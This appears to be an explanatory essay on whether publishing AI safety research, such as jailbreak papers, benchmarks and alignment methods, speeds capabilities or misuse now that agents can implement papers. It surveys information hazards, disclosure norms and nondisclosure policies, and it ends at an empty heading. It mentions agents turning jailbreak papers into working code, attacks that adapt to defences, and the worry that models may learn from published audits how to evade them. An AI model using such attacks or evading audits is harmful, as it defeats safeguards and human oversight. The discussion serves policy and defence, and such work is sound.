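# Whether publishing AI safety research speeds up capabilities or misuse, now that automated agents read it

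## What safety research publishes and how automated agents use it

AI safety research studies how AI systems fail, how people misuse them and how developers can prevent both. Researchers publish much of this work, often with code and data. It includes evaluations (tests of what a system can do or tends to do), benchmarks (fixed, shared sets of such tests with a score), attack methods such as jailbreaks (inputs that make a model give output its developer trained it to refuse) and training techniques for making models safer. Publication lets other people check the results and build defences on them. People who want to misuse AI systems and companies that want to build stronger ones can read the same papers. AI models can now also read a paper, write the code it describes, run that code and try to improve on the result, with little human work.

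### Information hazards and the two harms

Much of the vocabulary in this dispute comes from *Information Hazards* (2011) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the actual or possible spread of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Bostrom left open how common or serious such harms are and how they compare with the benefits of knowledge, so calling a paper an information hazard does not settle whether to publish it.

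Bostrom sorted information hazards by the form in which the information travels. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. For example, the idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard can arise even when every fact is already public, because an adversary must search through a huge number of possible ways to do harm, and a publication that singles out a potent one shortens the search. A template hazard comes from an example that others can imitate. Bostrom also listed signalling hazards, which come from what a message reveals about its sender, and evocation hazards, in which a vivid presentation sets off harmful mental states, but these matter less for technical papers.

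He also sorted hazards by effect, and two of his many categories fit the harms at issue here. An enemy hazard is information that makes an adversary stronger. This roughly matches the worry about misuse, that someone will use a safety paper to attack an AI system or to get a system to help hurt people. A development hazard is progress in a field that gives people new capabilities with bad consequences, whether or not they have an enemy in mind. In AI, the worry is that a developer with no ill intent will use a safety paper to build a more powerful system sooner, before adequate safeguards exist. When safety work helps make AI systems more powerful as a side effect, that help is called a capability externality.

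Misuse and speed-up fit Bostrom's categories only loosely. He called the boundary somewhat vague, and he counted a technology that lends itself to abuse by many kinds of people as a development hazard. But the two harms need different evidence. Investigators can sometimes trace an attack to a source. For a speed-up, the only record is the date the capability arrived, and nobody can observe when it would have arrived otherwise.

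### What a paper releases

A paper can release as little as the finding that something is possible. Bostrom noted that merely demonstrating an achievement can make others more likely to try to repeat it. The finding saves readers the search for a target worth the effort. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes a disputed case from mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had, in 88 hours, produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which is still under independent review. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had spent about a year on related problems with a collaborator, says the run began after word of their progress reached the company. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from his prompts to its coding agent. If Buckmaster is right about the order of events, news of progress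 was enough to start a very large effort.

A published score saves the reader the money and work of running the test. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four AI agents 100 machine-learning papers and asked each agent to reproduce one result per paper. The 396 runs that started cost $4,835, and three human graders split the work of scoring them all. In attack research, the usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get the result the attacker wanted. A reader can use it to decide which of several methods to try first.

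Test questions take expert time to write. *PAPERBENCHX* (UniPat AI, 2026) contains 93 tasks in which an agent must reproduce a published experiment in fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics. Building them took more than 1,000 hours of doctoral-level labour, about ten hours per task, and a released task saves its reader roughly that much time. UniPat AI released twelve tasks and kept the other 81 hidden, partly to limit contamination, which is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data.

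A reader who has a description of a method doesn't have to invent it but still has to do the engineering. Working code saves much of that work too. Salunkhe and colleagues measured the difference by sorting the papers they studied, all from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, by what the original researchers had released. The right-hand column gives the share of each kind among 687 papers from that conference.

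| What the researchers released | What the agent had to do | Best agent's reproduction rate | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and model weights | Run the experiment | 41% | 33% |
| Code and data, no weights | Train the model, then run it | 27% | 44% |
| No code, though the data are public | Write the method from the paper | 15% | 13% |

The drop from the top row to the bottom is fairly well supported. The strongest agent overall, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 14 of 34 papers in the top row and 4 of 33 in the bottom row, a statistically significant difference. The difference between the top and middle rows was not significant. Papers without code may be harder to reproduce for other reasons, and the agents, all newer than the papers, may have already learned from the released code. Either could inflate the gap. The study also left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their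 cost, so the rates are probably lower than the strongest current models would reach. *ClaroAI-Bench* covers a different field, biomedicine, and uses a different scoring scheme, but its results point in the same direction. Claude Code reproduced 20 of its 33 computational papers, and papers with accessible data and code scored 2.9 times as high on reproduction as restricted ones.

Transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, spare later readers trial and error. In one run by Salunkhe and colleagues, a software package would not install on the team's hardware. The agent rebuilt it from source, then rewrote a scoring program that had run out of memory and checked the new version against the old. The team published every graded transcript, so the next reader can copy both repairs. Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard*, a leaderboard for agents that rerun the code released with papers,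 publishes encrypted transcripts with instructions for decrypting them. Anyone who follows the instructions can read the transcripts, but a program that only collects web text cannot. Releases this detailed are still uncommon. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% came with code but only 38% with the transcripts or random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) that a reader needs to repeat a run.

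### How automated systems take in a paper

Gusev and Bernal Neira describe an agent as a language model "connected to tools and run in a loop". The tools might include a browser and a code interpreter. The loop lets the model see the result of each action before it chooses the next, so it can carry out tasks with many steps. Ding and colleagues reserve the term "autonomous research agent" for a system that picks its own next action in at least one stage of research, which excludes a model that a person prompts at every step.

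Agents can learn from papers during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text that can include papers and public code. How much a given paper contributes is hard to isolate. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), agents including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had 60 minutes and one graphics processor to replicate each paper, and every agent did worse on more recent papers. The researchers speculate that pretraining data contain less about newer work. They also note that newer papers tend to use more computing power, which makes it harder to design a small version that still works, so the decline is weak evidence about the effect of training text. Withdrawing a paper does not remove it from models that have already learned from it. If a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its parameters,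 the developer cannot recall the copies either.

An agent can also look up a paper while it works, so the delay between publication and use may be minutes. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of off-the-shelf coding agents a short statement of scope, a set of papers and computing tools, and let them fetch more of either. They supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that a full review would take them months. They found no major scientific errors in the part they checked, but they do not claim that all of the work is correct or new.

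Implementation, in which an agent turns a paper's text into running code, is the use that matters most for this dispute. *PaperBench* (2025), an early test, gave the agent a machine-learning paper with some clarifications and required it to write all the code itself. Results since then depend heavily on the material. Princeton has declared its benchmark solved, but agents in that benchmark start from released code. In *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), agents turned 30 jailbreak papers into working code in an average of 28.2 minutes each, using the text alone for eight of them. *PAPERBENCHX* tested ten set-ups, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the best fully reproduced only 13 of 93 experiments. Those tasks require specialised simulation software and many physical judgements that the papers leave out, whereas a jailbreak is often a short prompt or program. Agents can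 therefore already implement some safety papers quickly, but others remain difficult.

An automated research loop goes further than reproduction. An agent proposes a method, implements it, measures the result and tries again. In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two such systems that Ding and colleagues describe, a language model proposes programs, an automatic evaluator runs and scores them, and the system uses the scores to choose which programs to keep. A safety paper can supply both the starting point and the scoring method that a loop needs, for instance a published attack and the test that measures its success rate.

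### Counting harms averted and harms added

A simple sum keeps the factual questions apart. The net effect of a publication is

$$D - M - K$$

where D is the harm averted because defenders learned something, M is the harm from added misuse and K is the harm from faster capabilities. A positive total favours publication. All three terms compare the world with the publication to the world without it. Counterfactual uplift is how much better someone does with a publication than they would have done without it. If attackers already had the technique, their uplift is close to zero and so is M, however alarming the paper. The same rule cuts D when the maker of the system already knew of the weakness, and it cuts K when a competitor would have published the same training method a month later.

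Researchers already weigh these factors without using the letters. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how fragile AI-search citations are, defends its publication on the grounds that manipulators can already buy the know-how (so M is small) and that defenders need the measurements to set priorities (so D is large). The researchers released their results but withheld the templates for generating content, which would have directly lowered the barrier to misuse. The total can therefore differ for each thing a paper might release.

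This case and its numbers are invented. A team finds a weakness in software that 100 companies use. Some criminals already know about it, and if no paper is published, each company has a 50% chance of a break-in over the coming year. Each break-in causes one unit of loss, so the expected total loss is 50 units. To fix the weakness, a company must first reproduce the attack on its own system. K is 1 in every version of the case.

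If people have to do that work by hand, few do it. Ten companies fix the weakness, which prevents 5 expected break-ins, and attackers who learned from the paper add 2.

Now suppose agents make the work almost effortless. Of the 100 companies, 80 are willing to fix the weakness and 20 never will. If the 80 fix it before the new attackers start, they avert 40 break-ins. The attackers then break into the other 20, which would have suffered 10 break-ins anyway, so M is 10. If the attackers start first, they break into 60 companies before any fix is ready, and 30 of those break-ins are extra. Of the remaining 40 companies, 32 fix the weakness, which averts 16 break-ins. The attackers break into the other 8, and 4 of those break-ins are extra, so M is 34.

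| Invented case | D | M | K | D − M − K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation by hand | 5 | 2 | 1 | +2 |
| Agents, companies act first | 40 | 10 | 1 | +29 |
| Agents, attackers act first | 16 | 34 | 1 | −19 |

Easier implementation raises both D and M whichever side is quicker, but whether the total is positive or negative depends on which side acts first. This is why security researchers track the time to exploit, the time between the public disclosure of a software weakness and the first known attack that uses it. The total also depends on the assumed risk of a break-in without the paper. If that risk had been only one in ten for each company, the total would be −11 even with the companies acting first, because the paper would then have caused most of the attacks on the twenty unprotected companies.

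Three positions follow from different guesses about these terms. People who favour open publication expect D to exceed M and K in most cases. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports a version of this position that adds that restriction concentrates power, while broad access may speed up countermeasures. People who favour withholding by default expect M and K to be large and hard to reverse once agents can act on a paper quickly, so they want researchers to show that a release is safe before they make it. People who favour deciding case by case expect the total to differ by type of result and by reader. They rely on coordinated disclosure (telling a system's maker about a weakness first and publishing after an agreed delay), gated access (releasing code, data or details only to approved applicants), or a procedure like the one in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety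 and Alignment Research* (2026), where a named review committee decides what to withhold and signs a public log.

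## The case for publishing openly

People who favour open publication take most of their reasoning from computer security, where researchers have shared software flaws publicly since the late 1980s.

### The full-disclosure tradition

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, published six rules for military ciphers. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, requires a cipher to stay safe even if the enemy gets hold of it. In the modern version, which Fabien Petitcolas gives in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, security must lie only in the choice of key, and designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge. Users can pick a new key if one leaks, but replacing a design that thousands of people already use is slow and expensive.

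As Petitcolas notes elsewhere, this rule requires designers to work as if the method were public, but they need not publish it. The argument for publishing attacks needs a further claim about how companies and attackers behave. The best-known version of that claim is in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2007).

Full disclosure means publishing the details of a weakness. Schneier argued that the case for secrecy depends on two false assumptions: that attackers cannot find weaknesses on their own, and that software companies will pay to fix weaknesses nobody has heard of. A weakness mostly hurts the company's customers, so the company has little reason to spend money on fixing it until it becomes a public embarrassment.

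Schneier's evidence for this was historical. At first, researchers reported flaws privately, and companies ignored them or sometimes threatened to sue. Then researchers announced that a flaw existed but withheld the details, and companies called it "theoretical". Companies started making repairs only when researchers published everything. Schneier approved of the later practice of giving companies a head start, but thought it worked only because they knew publication could follow. He accepted that attackers also read the details, but judged that the benefits of publishing usually far outweigh this. In *Boston Court's Meddling With "Full Disclosure" Is Unwelcome* (2008), he sided with a Dutch court that had attributed the damage from a flawed chip to the maker's decision to produce and sell it, not to an article about the chip.

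Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, apply this tradition to AI. They concede that hiding a design makes it harder to attack, because the attacker must first work out how it functions, but they object to relying on that. The flaw exists whether or not anyone writes about it, and a paper about one system shows the designers of other systems what to avoid. They also report that most security researchers now prefer coordinated disclosure, so current practice is more cautious than the phrase "full disclosure" suggests.

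Some data support the claim that makers fix flaws that have been made public. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. A conference version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), estimated that instant disclosure brought patches almost 29 days sooner. A blog post, *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), reanalysed the data, which cover 2001 to 2003, and concluded that patches for privately reported flaws took about 35% longer. That conclusion appears to be backwards, because the figure comes from a Cox model, which estimates the rate at which patches appear, so the positive effect for private reports means faster patching. The model also gives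 a positive effect for open-source vendors, which fits this reading because Arora and colleagues found that those vendors patch faster. The blogger calls the model's quality very poor, so the reanalysis does not overturn the original study, but it should not count as a second study in Schneier's favour. The original study also covers software from more than twenty years ago.

### What secrecy would cost AI safety

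Testing a new defence only against last year's attacks doesn't show whether it would stop newer ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) makes this point about defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (hostile instructions planted in material that a model reads). Stronger attacks adapted to these defences can get past them. A good score on a security benchmark can also leave important stages of an attack untested. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) reviewed the main security benchmarks for AI agents and found that they leave out such stages, including linking several weaknesses together.

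Publication helps here only if defenders rerun their tests when a new attack appears, and only if it achieves something that a private message would not. If the attack works on one company's model, a private message may do just as well. If it works on a defence that many developers use, the researcher may not know whom to tell. Hall and colleagues think this will be common in AI, where the people affected by a flaw can include the model's maker, the owners of its training data and the people described in that data.

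Another argument for publishing is that it lets outsiders scrutinize safety claims as well as attacks. A company that says its model passed a safety test has an interest in the result, and nobody else can judge the test without knowing the questions, the scoring and how much contamination may have raised the score. Cryptographers address the same problem with open competitions. The US standards agency NIST requires a full public description of every candidate method, and anyone may try to break it before people depend on it. In AI, Hall and colleagues report that the terms of service of many prominent tools forbid or discourage such scrutiny, and that some researchers have been told to redact their findings.

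Some evidence suggests that companies also hold back their own safety research. The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from current and former staff. It cites an April 2025 report in the *Financial Times* that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of papers that might make its Gemini models look bad. The accounts from OpenAI conflict. Steven Adler, a former employee, says he met resistance on several projects that drew attention to extinction-level risks. Leo Gao, who worked there when the post appeared, says the company publishes most of its research on such risks. The post describes itself as speculative in places and suggests that lack of time explains most unpublished work.

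The argument from scrutiny holds only if outsiders have the skill, access and time to check, and if a confidential auditor could not do the job. An auditor could confirm a company's claim without releasing anything, and the same post recommends such audits. But a confidential audit does not let a second group, with different assumptions, find the auditor's mistakes.

Secrecy can also concentrate knowledge. If each large laboratory keeps its safety methods to itself, the others must rediscover them or release models without them, and the laboratory that pulls ahead may be one with lower standards. Schneier argued that attackers do their own research, so secrecy mainly keeps defenders ignorant. That argument is stronger for a state intelligence service, which may well have the technique already, than for a teenager with a grudge, who probably doesn't. *On closed-door AI safety research* leaves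 jailbreaks out of its case for openness for roughly this reason, and favours withholding the details of successful attacks on capable models already in public use. The argument about concentrated knowledge therefore applies better to methods for making models safer than to methods for attacking them. Safety methods can still make models more capable, which the post accepts as a legitimate reason to withhold some of them.

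### When defenders have agents too

The most direct recent defence of publication that takes AI agents into account is *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, an opinion column in the trade publication SC Media by Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7. Proof-of-concept code is a small program that shows that a weakness is real. McKee opens with an example that counts against his position, in which attackers in December 2025 used public proof-of-concept code for React2Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used web technology, and targeted more than 50 organisations within hours. He also accepts that such code lets unskilled people run attacks they don't understand.

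McKee still thinks publication is usually right, because capable attackers will write their own code if the flaw is valuable enough, and if only they have it, defenders can't test whether their detection works. He says AI has also made defenders faster, since a security vendor can now give published attack code to a model and get rules for detecting the attack within seconds. He offers no measurements for this, and his employer sells such defences. The argument also requires defenders to be able to deploy what their agents produce about as fast as attackers can, because a detection rule has no effect until someone installs it.

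Zhuo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering the attacker's economics. An agent can try thousands of targets at almost no extra cost, so an attacker can profit even if most attempts fail. Safety training and filters do little against someone who runs an open-weight model and can retrain it. They conclude that attacks by agents are inevitable and that defenders need to build attacking agents first, to learn what to expect. They would confine those agents to audited test networks rather than release them, and use the findings to train agents that can only defend. Their paper makes a good case for studying attacks and publishing better benchmarks, but it doesn't support publishing everything.

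Agents that do safety research could also use open papers as starting points for new experiments, but they could use a withheld paper only if their operators had access to it.

Recent reports suggest that withholding details may protect less than it used to. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source maintainer whose own agents found a way to exploit a flaw from a rough idea of what it was about, before the public patch existed. This also counts against open publication, because attackers with agents can act sooner on a full description. The example is one maintainer's experience, and he already knew the software well.

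In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao warns that researchers may stop sharing promising directions at all, because a mere rumour can set off a huge AI effort on a problem. He expects this to do "serious long-term damage to the future of the field" if it happens. He was writing about open research problems, where researchers who share a direction risk being beaten to the result. Safety researchers have that worry too, whatever they think about misuse.

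### The marginal-risk test

Advocates of openness often respond to a worrying example by asking how much risk it adds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for assessing this marginal risk, which is the extra risk a release creates beyond what existing technology or a more restricted release already allows. Counterfactual uplift relies on the same kind of comparison. The procedure was written for open-weight models, but it also suits papers.

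The procedure has six steps. An analyst names the threat and who would carry it out, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without the release. The analyst then presents the evidence that the release adds to the risk, assesses how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete.

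The marginal risk test, which compares the risk from open models with the risk from existing technology, doesn't always favour release. "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models", published in early 2024, concluded that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had tools for this and there was no known case of malicious use. It assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not upset the balance. Agents have improved so much since then that this conclusion is out of date. The paper found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open models let non-experts produce images of a chosen person on an ordinary computer, and nobody could recall the models once they were released.

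In the study *Jailbreak Foundry*, agents turned thirty jailbreak papers into working code. Suppose the researchers are deciding whether to release that code.

| Step | Applied to releasing the code |
|---|---|
| Threat | Someone with little technical skill wants output that a model's developer trained it to refuse |
| Existing risk | Descriptions of all thirty methods are already public |
| Existing defences | Refusal training and filters on hosted models; on open-weight models, users can remove both |
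| Marginal risk | The code saves about 28 minutes of agent time per method, or 14 hours for all thirty, plus the work of building the system that wrote it |
| Ease of defence | Companies can run the code against their next hosted model; nobody can update copies of an open-weight model |
| Assumptions | Attackers have agents about as good as the researchers', and the methods still work on current models |

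The code adds little for an attacker who already runs capable coding agents and more for one who doesn't. Either could use the ready-made set to try every method on a new model and keep whichever works best. On these facts, the marginal risk seems modest.

That answer depends heavily on the baseline. The code adds little risk because the thirty papers are already public, but the papers and code together might add a great deal compared with a world in which nobody had published the papers. If researchers measure each release against everything already released, they can find that every step adds little risk while the total grows large. Kapoor and colleagues allow for other baselines, including hypothetical ones, but an analyst has to choose to use them. Agents also change which part of a release carries the risk. If an agent can write the code from the text in half an hour, withholding the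 code delays misuse by only half an hour, and most of the marginal risk is in the text.

Kapoor and colleagues say their framework is not enough to decide whether to release something. It has no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits, and it can't account for risks nobody has thought of. In the earlier sum, it helps estimate M, but D and K have to be estimated some other way.

### Flaws that nobody can repair

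Schneier's argument was about companies that could fix their products but would not. The security blogger Rich (2007), in *How Full Disclosure is Like Torture*, objected that most users lack the time or skill to protect themselves and must wait for the vendor, so publishing before telling the vendor helps attackers more than defenders. With AI models, the vendor may not have a fix either. Zhuo and colleagues point out that people keep finding new jailbreaks, that cheap retraining weakens a model's safety training, and that developers can't effectively update the safeguards on open-weight models. Hall and colleagues mention a comparison with biosecurity, where flaws are similarly hard to fix because no company can patch the human immune system.

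Flaws that nobody knows how to fix are a serious problem for the case for publishing openly. Public embarrassment can make a reluctant company act, but it can't produce a fix that nobody has found. A paper describing such a flaw still helps attackers, but it helps defenders much less.

The best reply comes from Hall and colleagues' case study of anonymised data. From the late 1990s, researchers repeatedly showed that they could identify people in supposedly anonymous datasets. Nobody found a way to guarantee perfect anonymity, and data already released could not be taken back. But organisations now seem less willing to publish data that would do damage if someone identified the people in it, and researchers developed differential privacy, a mathematical framework for reasoning about some of these risks. People learned from the published research which protections they couldn't rely on, and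 a hospital that reads about an unfixable attack on AI agents can likewise refuse to give its agent access to patient records.

That reply covers people who can choose whether to rely on the system. It doesn't help the victim of a fraud carried out with a jailbroken open-weight model, who had no such choice and can only be protected by defences outside the model. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of sexual images, where nobody can withdraw the models but online platforms can still take down the pictures. A platform can do that if it knows such images are possible and what they look like, and it doesn't need working code to produce them. So when the model itself can't be fixed, the case for publishing the finding is stronger than the case for publishing everything needed to repeat it.

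## The case for withholding by default

Some researchers would withhold results by default, even the bare finding. They worry more about faster capabilities progress than about misuse, so they expect K to be large in the earlier sum.

### Leake's argument

In 2024, the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake made a five-step argument for an especially strict version of this view. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while capabilities research is work on making them more powerful. Leake expected disaster if the first superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, was unaligned.

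1. Building an aligned superintelligence is much harder than building just any superintelligence. A publication therefore does good only if it speeds up alignment more than capabilities.
2. Far more people work on capabilities than on alignment, and they have more money and equipment.
3. Alignment needs more sequential time, which is time that extra workers can't save because each piece of work has to wait for the one before.
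4. Ideas about AI rarely help only alignment. A design for an aligned system is a few changes away from a design for an unaligned one, and a method that makes models more helpful or easier to understand will work for anyone.
5. A shared insight therefore usually helps capabilities more, so researchers should discuss it only with trusted colleagues.

The case for withholding by default depends mainly on the claim that ideas that help alignment usually help capabilities too. If capabilities researchers had no use for alignment papers, it wouldn't matter how many read them.

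The difference in numbers can even be a reason to publish. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Leake that over ten times as many people seem to work on capabilities as on safety. If the two groups are equally able, moving every safety researcher to capabilities work would speed it up by less than 10%. Their safety papers presumably help much less than that. But if withholding those papers halved the pace of safety research, all safety work would take twice as long.

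Suppose, with invented numbers, that solving alignment would take 12 years at the present pace and building superintelligence would take 10. On Greenblatt's figures, withholding research would delay superintelligence by at most a year, to year 11, and delay alignment to year 24. Withholding would narrow the gap between the two only if it added less than a year to the alignment work, which means slowing that work by less than about 8%. Greenblatt's reply assumes that safety researchers are no better at finding capability improvements than the people who look for them full-time. Another commenter disputed this assumption, pointing to a safety technique that had helped OpenAI turn its text predictors into a popular product.

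The point about sequential time also supports arguments both for and against withholding. If researchers can't speed up each other's alignment work much, the field loses little when they stop sharing results. But the same percentage slowdown delays a longer project by more years.

Leake answered some objections in advance. Leake argued that drawing attention to an idea that is already public can do harm by spreading it further, much as in Bostrom's attention hazard, and that even a small contribution to capabilities is in the wrong direction. In the discussion that followed, Leake was less absolute, and said that research on which goals to give an AI is usually better to publish than research on how to make it adopt them. Leake also said the post was meant to make researchers weigh whether to publish, because many do so without thinking about it.

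### Organisations that adopted the rule

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment, had adopted a similar rule six years earlier. MIRI's *2018 update* (2018) described most of its research as "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the organisation unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. The Axios report *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described this as the most extreme reaction yet to worries about openness in AI research.

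MIRI's main reason was that nobody can tell in advance where a basic insight will lead. It wanted to spread alignment insights as widely as possible if they were like interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors by computing an upper and a lower bound for each result and doesn't make any calculation faster. But they might instead be like probability theory, which was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, even though a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. Publishing insights of that kind could speed up capabilities, and it might take years to find out. MIRI accepted that this risk matters less if powerful AI is close, because developers would then build it with existing methods, but it didn't want a policy that was safe only in that case.

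MIRI also adopted the rule because its researchers had noticed that they avoided whole lines of thought in case the results were dangerous to share. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. MIRI expected the rule to make it harder to hire, raise funds and get outside feedback, but predicted that research would go significantly faster overall.

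Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the private project its leaders had been most excited about had "largely failed". Nate Soares, the executive director, didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. He didn't blame secrecy, and the failure is only weak evidence against the rule, since ambitious research often fails in public too. But the predicted speed-up produced no success that outsiders could see.

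In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its account of the change doesn't mention the nondisclosure rule. It now wants governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts such an agreement, which would restrict research that contributes to the most advanced general AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that AI would keep improving under controls on computer chips alone, because data and algorithms would still get better, but it takes no position on exactly which research to prohibit. A treaty would deal with one weakness of voluntary withholding, which is that alignment researchers can withhold only their own work.

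Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, published a more detailed rule in July 2022, its *Internal Infohazard Policy*. The policy covers only information that could speed up capabilities. It classes projects as secret (open to named individuals), private (open to certain groups) or public. Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities should start as secret. A private project can become public only if everyone working on it and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. The policy even treats Conjecture's interest in an already published technique as sensitive, because that interest might draw others' attention to it.

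Conjecture kept the groups small because secrets get harder to keep as more people know them. If each of 30 people independently has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.95^30, or about 21%. Even at 99% each, it is only about 74%.

One early reader warned that waiting for unanimous consent and outside reviewers could stretch a decision from days to months. Another asked for a progress report after six months, but noted that the report itself might leak information. There appears to be no public account of how the policy worked in practice.

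### Obscurity as protection

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, started from nearly the opposite default in his principles of privacy for alignment research. He argued that most theoretical work needs no protection because nobody cares about it, and estimated that the median paper gets roughly zero citations from anyone but its authors. Making a theoretical idea work usually takes months and often requires further insights, so AI developers sensibly ignore most ideas until they see an impressive demonstration.

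He therefore advised theorists not to worry much about privacy if they publish no such demonstrations, aren't well known outside the alignment field, and have results that wouldn't directly advance capabilities. He would keep directly useful results private, though he expected most secrecy to last only until a small test showed whether an idea mattered. He thought precautions against spies made sense only for work that spies were likely to notice and that would bring very large capability gains at once.

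Steven Byrnes, who also works on alignment, objected that the reader to worry about is a pioneer working on the next big idea, not the typical AI developer. Such a person will search obscure papers for a missing piece and recognise it without a demonstration. Wentworth largely accepted this. Another commenter pointed out that alignment work that nobody notices can't do much for alignment either.

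AI agents weaken the protection that Wentworth described. They can search obscure papers as Byrnes's pioneers do, and they can shorten the months of engineering that used to follow. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says he finds it helpful to read papers while asking "how would an AI use this". The protection may already be almost gone for papers that describe a short program, like many of those in *Jailbreak Foundry*, but it is still substantial for papers that leave a lot to judgement, like those in *PAPERBENCHX*. Much alignment theory doesn't describe anything to build, so agents change less there. Agents therefore add most to the case for withholding practical methods, and least to the case for withholding the abstract insights that worried MIRI.

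### Details scattered over thousands of papers

Wentworth's principles apply to one result at a time, so using them could miss a danger that comes from combining many results. According to the assembly argument, dangerous details are scattered across thousands of papers, each harmless alone. Almost nobody has the time and skill to read them all, so the work of finding and combining the details used to be a safeguard. A model can do that work and summarize the result.

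If this is right, it is a strong reason to prefer a default rule to reviewing papers one by one, which, like the marginal-risk test, can miss a growing total risk.

The argument is easier to make for biology than for AI. One proponent, writing on a forum, was thinking of papers that together might help someone cause a pandemic, and called publishing AI research "a tricky call". For AI, this person mainly opposed publishing single advances with large effects, which would be dangerous even without being combined with other work. Examples were a method that drastically cuts computing costs or one that makes systems much better at planning over long periods.

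An experiment could test the argument on a harmless problem whose solution needs details from many papers. One group of agents would get the full collection. Another would get the collection without the relevant papers, to show whether agents could work out the answer anyway. Human experts would get the full collection and a realistic amount of time. The results would support the argument if only the agents with the full collection usually succeeded and no single paper was enough for them to do so.

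No one appears to have tested whether agents accomplish more with a set of safety papers than without it. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave agents papers, and the agents produced new drafts and proofs. This shows that agents can build on several papers at once, but nobody repeated the work without the papers. *automated alignment research abductively* describes an automated assistant that reads papers and generates plausible new ones similar to them. This illustrates how an agent might combine papers, though a plausible paper can still be wrong.

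Even a positive result wouldn't show that researchers should withhold their next paper. Thousands of papers are already public, so withholding another helps only if it contains a detail that models lack and can't derive. Defenders could also use models to find dangerous combinations first.

### Whether automation favours capabilities

Leake's argument was about human researchers, but alignment may also be slower than capabilities when agents do the research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that many alignment research tasks lack clear criteria for success and that human judgement on these tasks is systematically flawed. Agents could therefore produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, even without trying to deceive anyone. Automated research works best when a program can score each attempt. Many capability goals,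 such as a higher benchmark result or faster training, can be scored this way, so automation could widen the gap between capabilities and alignment research.

Anthropic has evidence that agents can do some alignment research well. Its agents searched for ways to correct specific alignment failures, including deception. Their best method against deception improved safety scores without reducing the model's capabilities, still worked on a model 4.5 times larger, and beat ideas from experienced researchers. This shows that automation can help alignment research as well as capabilities research. The result doesn't refute Bowkis and colleagues, because these agents had a score to improve.

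Africa (2026) writes in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that AI is quickly taking over technical execution, but that people still have to turn vague concerns into precise questions and decide which ones matter. He doesn't expect that to change within 18 months. This supports Leake's claim that alignment will take longer, but it also makes withholding research more harmful, because researchers choose better questions when they hear each other's objections, and agents can't yet replace those conversations.

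Some recent versions of the argument give a different reason for withholding. *When Publishing Safety Research Makes AI More Dangerous* argues that models may learn from published audits how to evade them. *Is Open Alignment Research Creating an Infohazard?* asks how researchers could still collaborate without adding to the material models might learn from. Leake had faced the same difficulty, and admitted that no system existed for sharing alignment research privately, but advised researchers to keep their ideas to themselves until one did.

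### What silence costs and what it prevents

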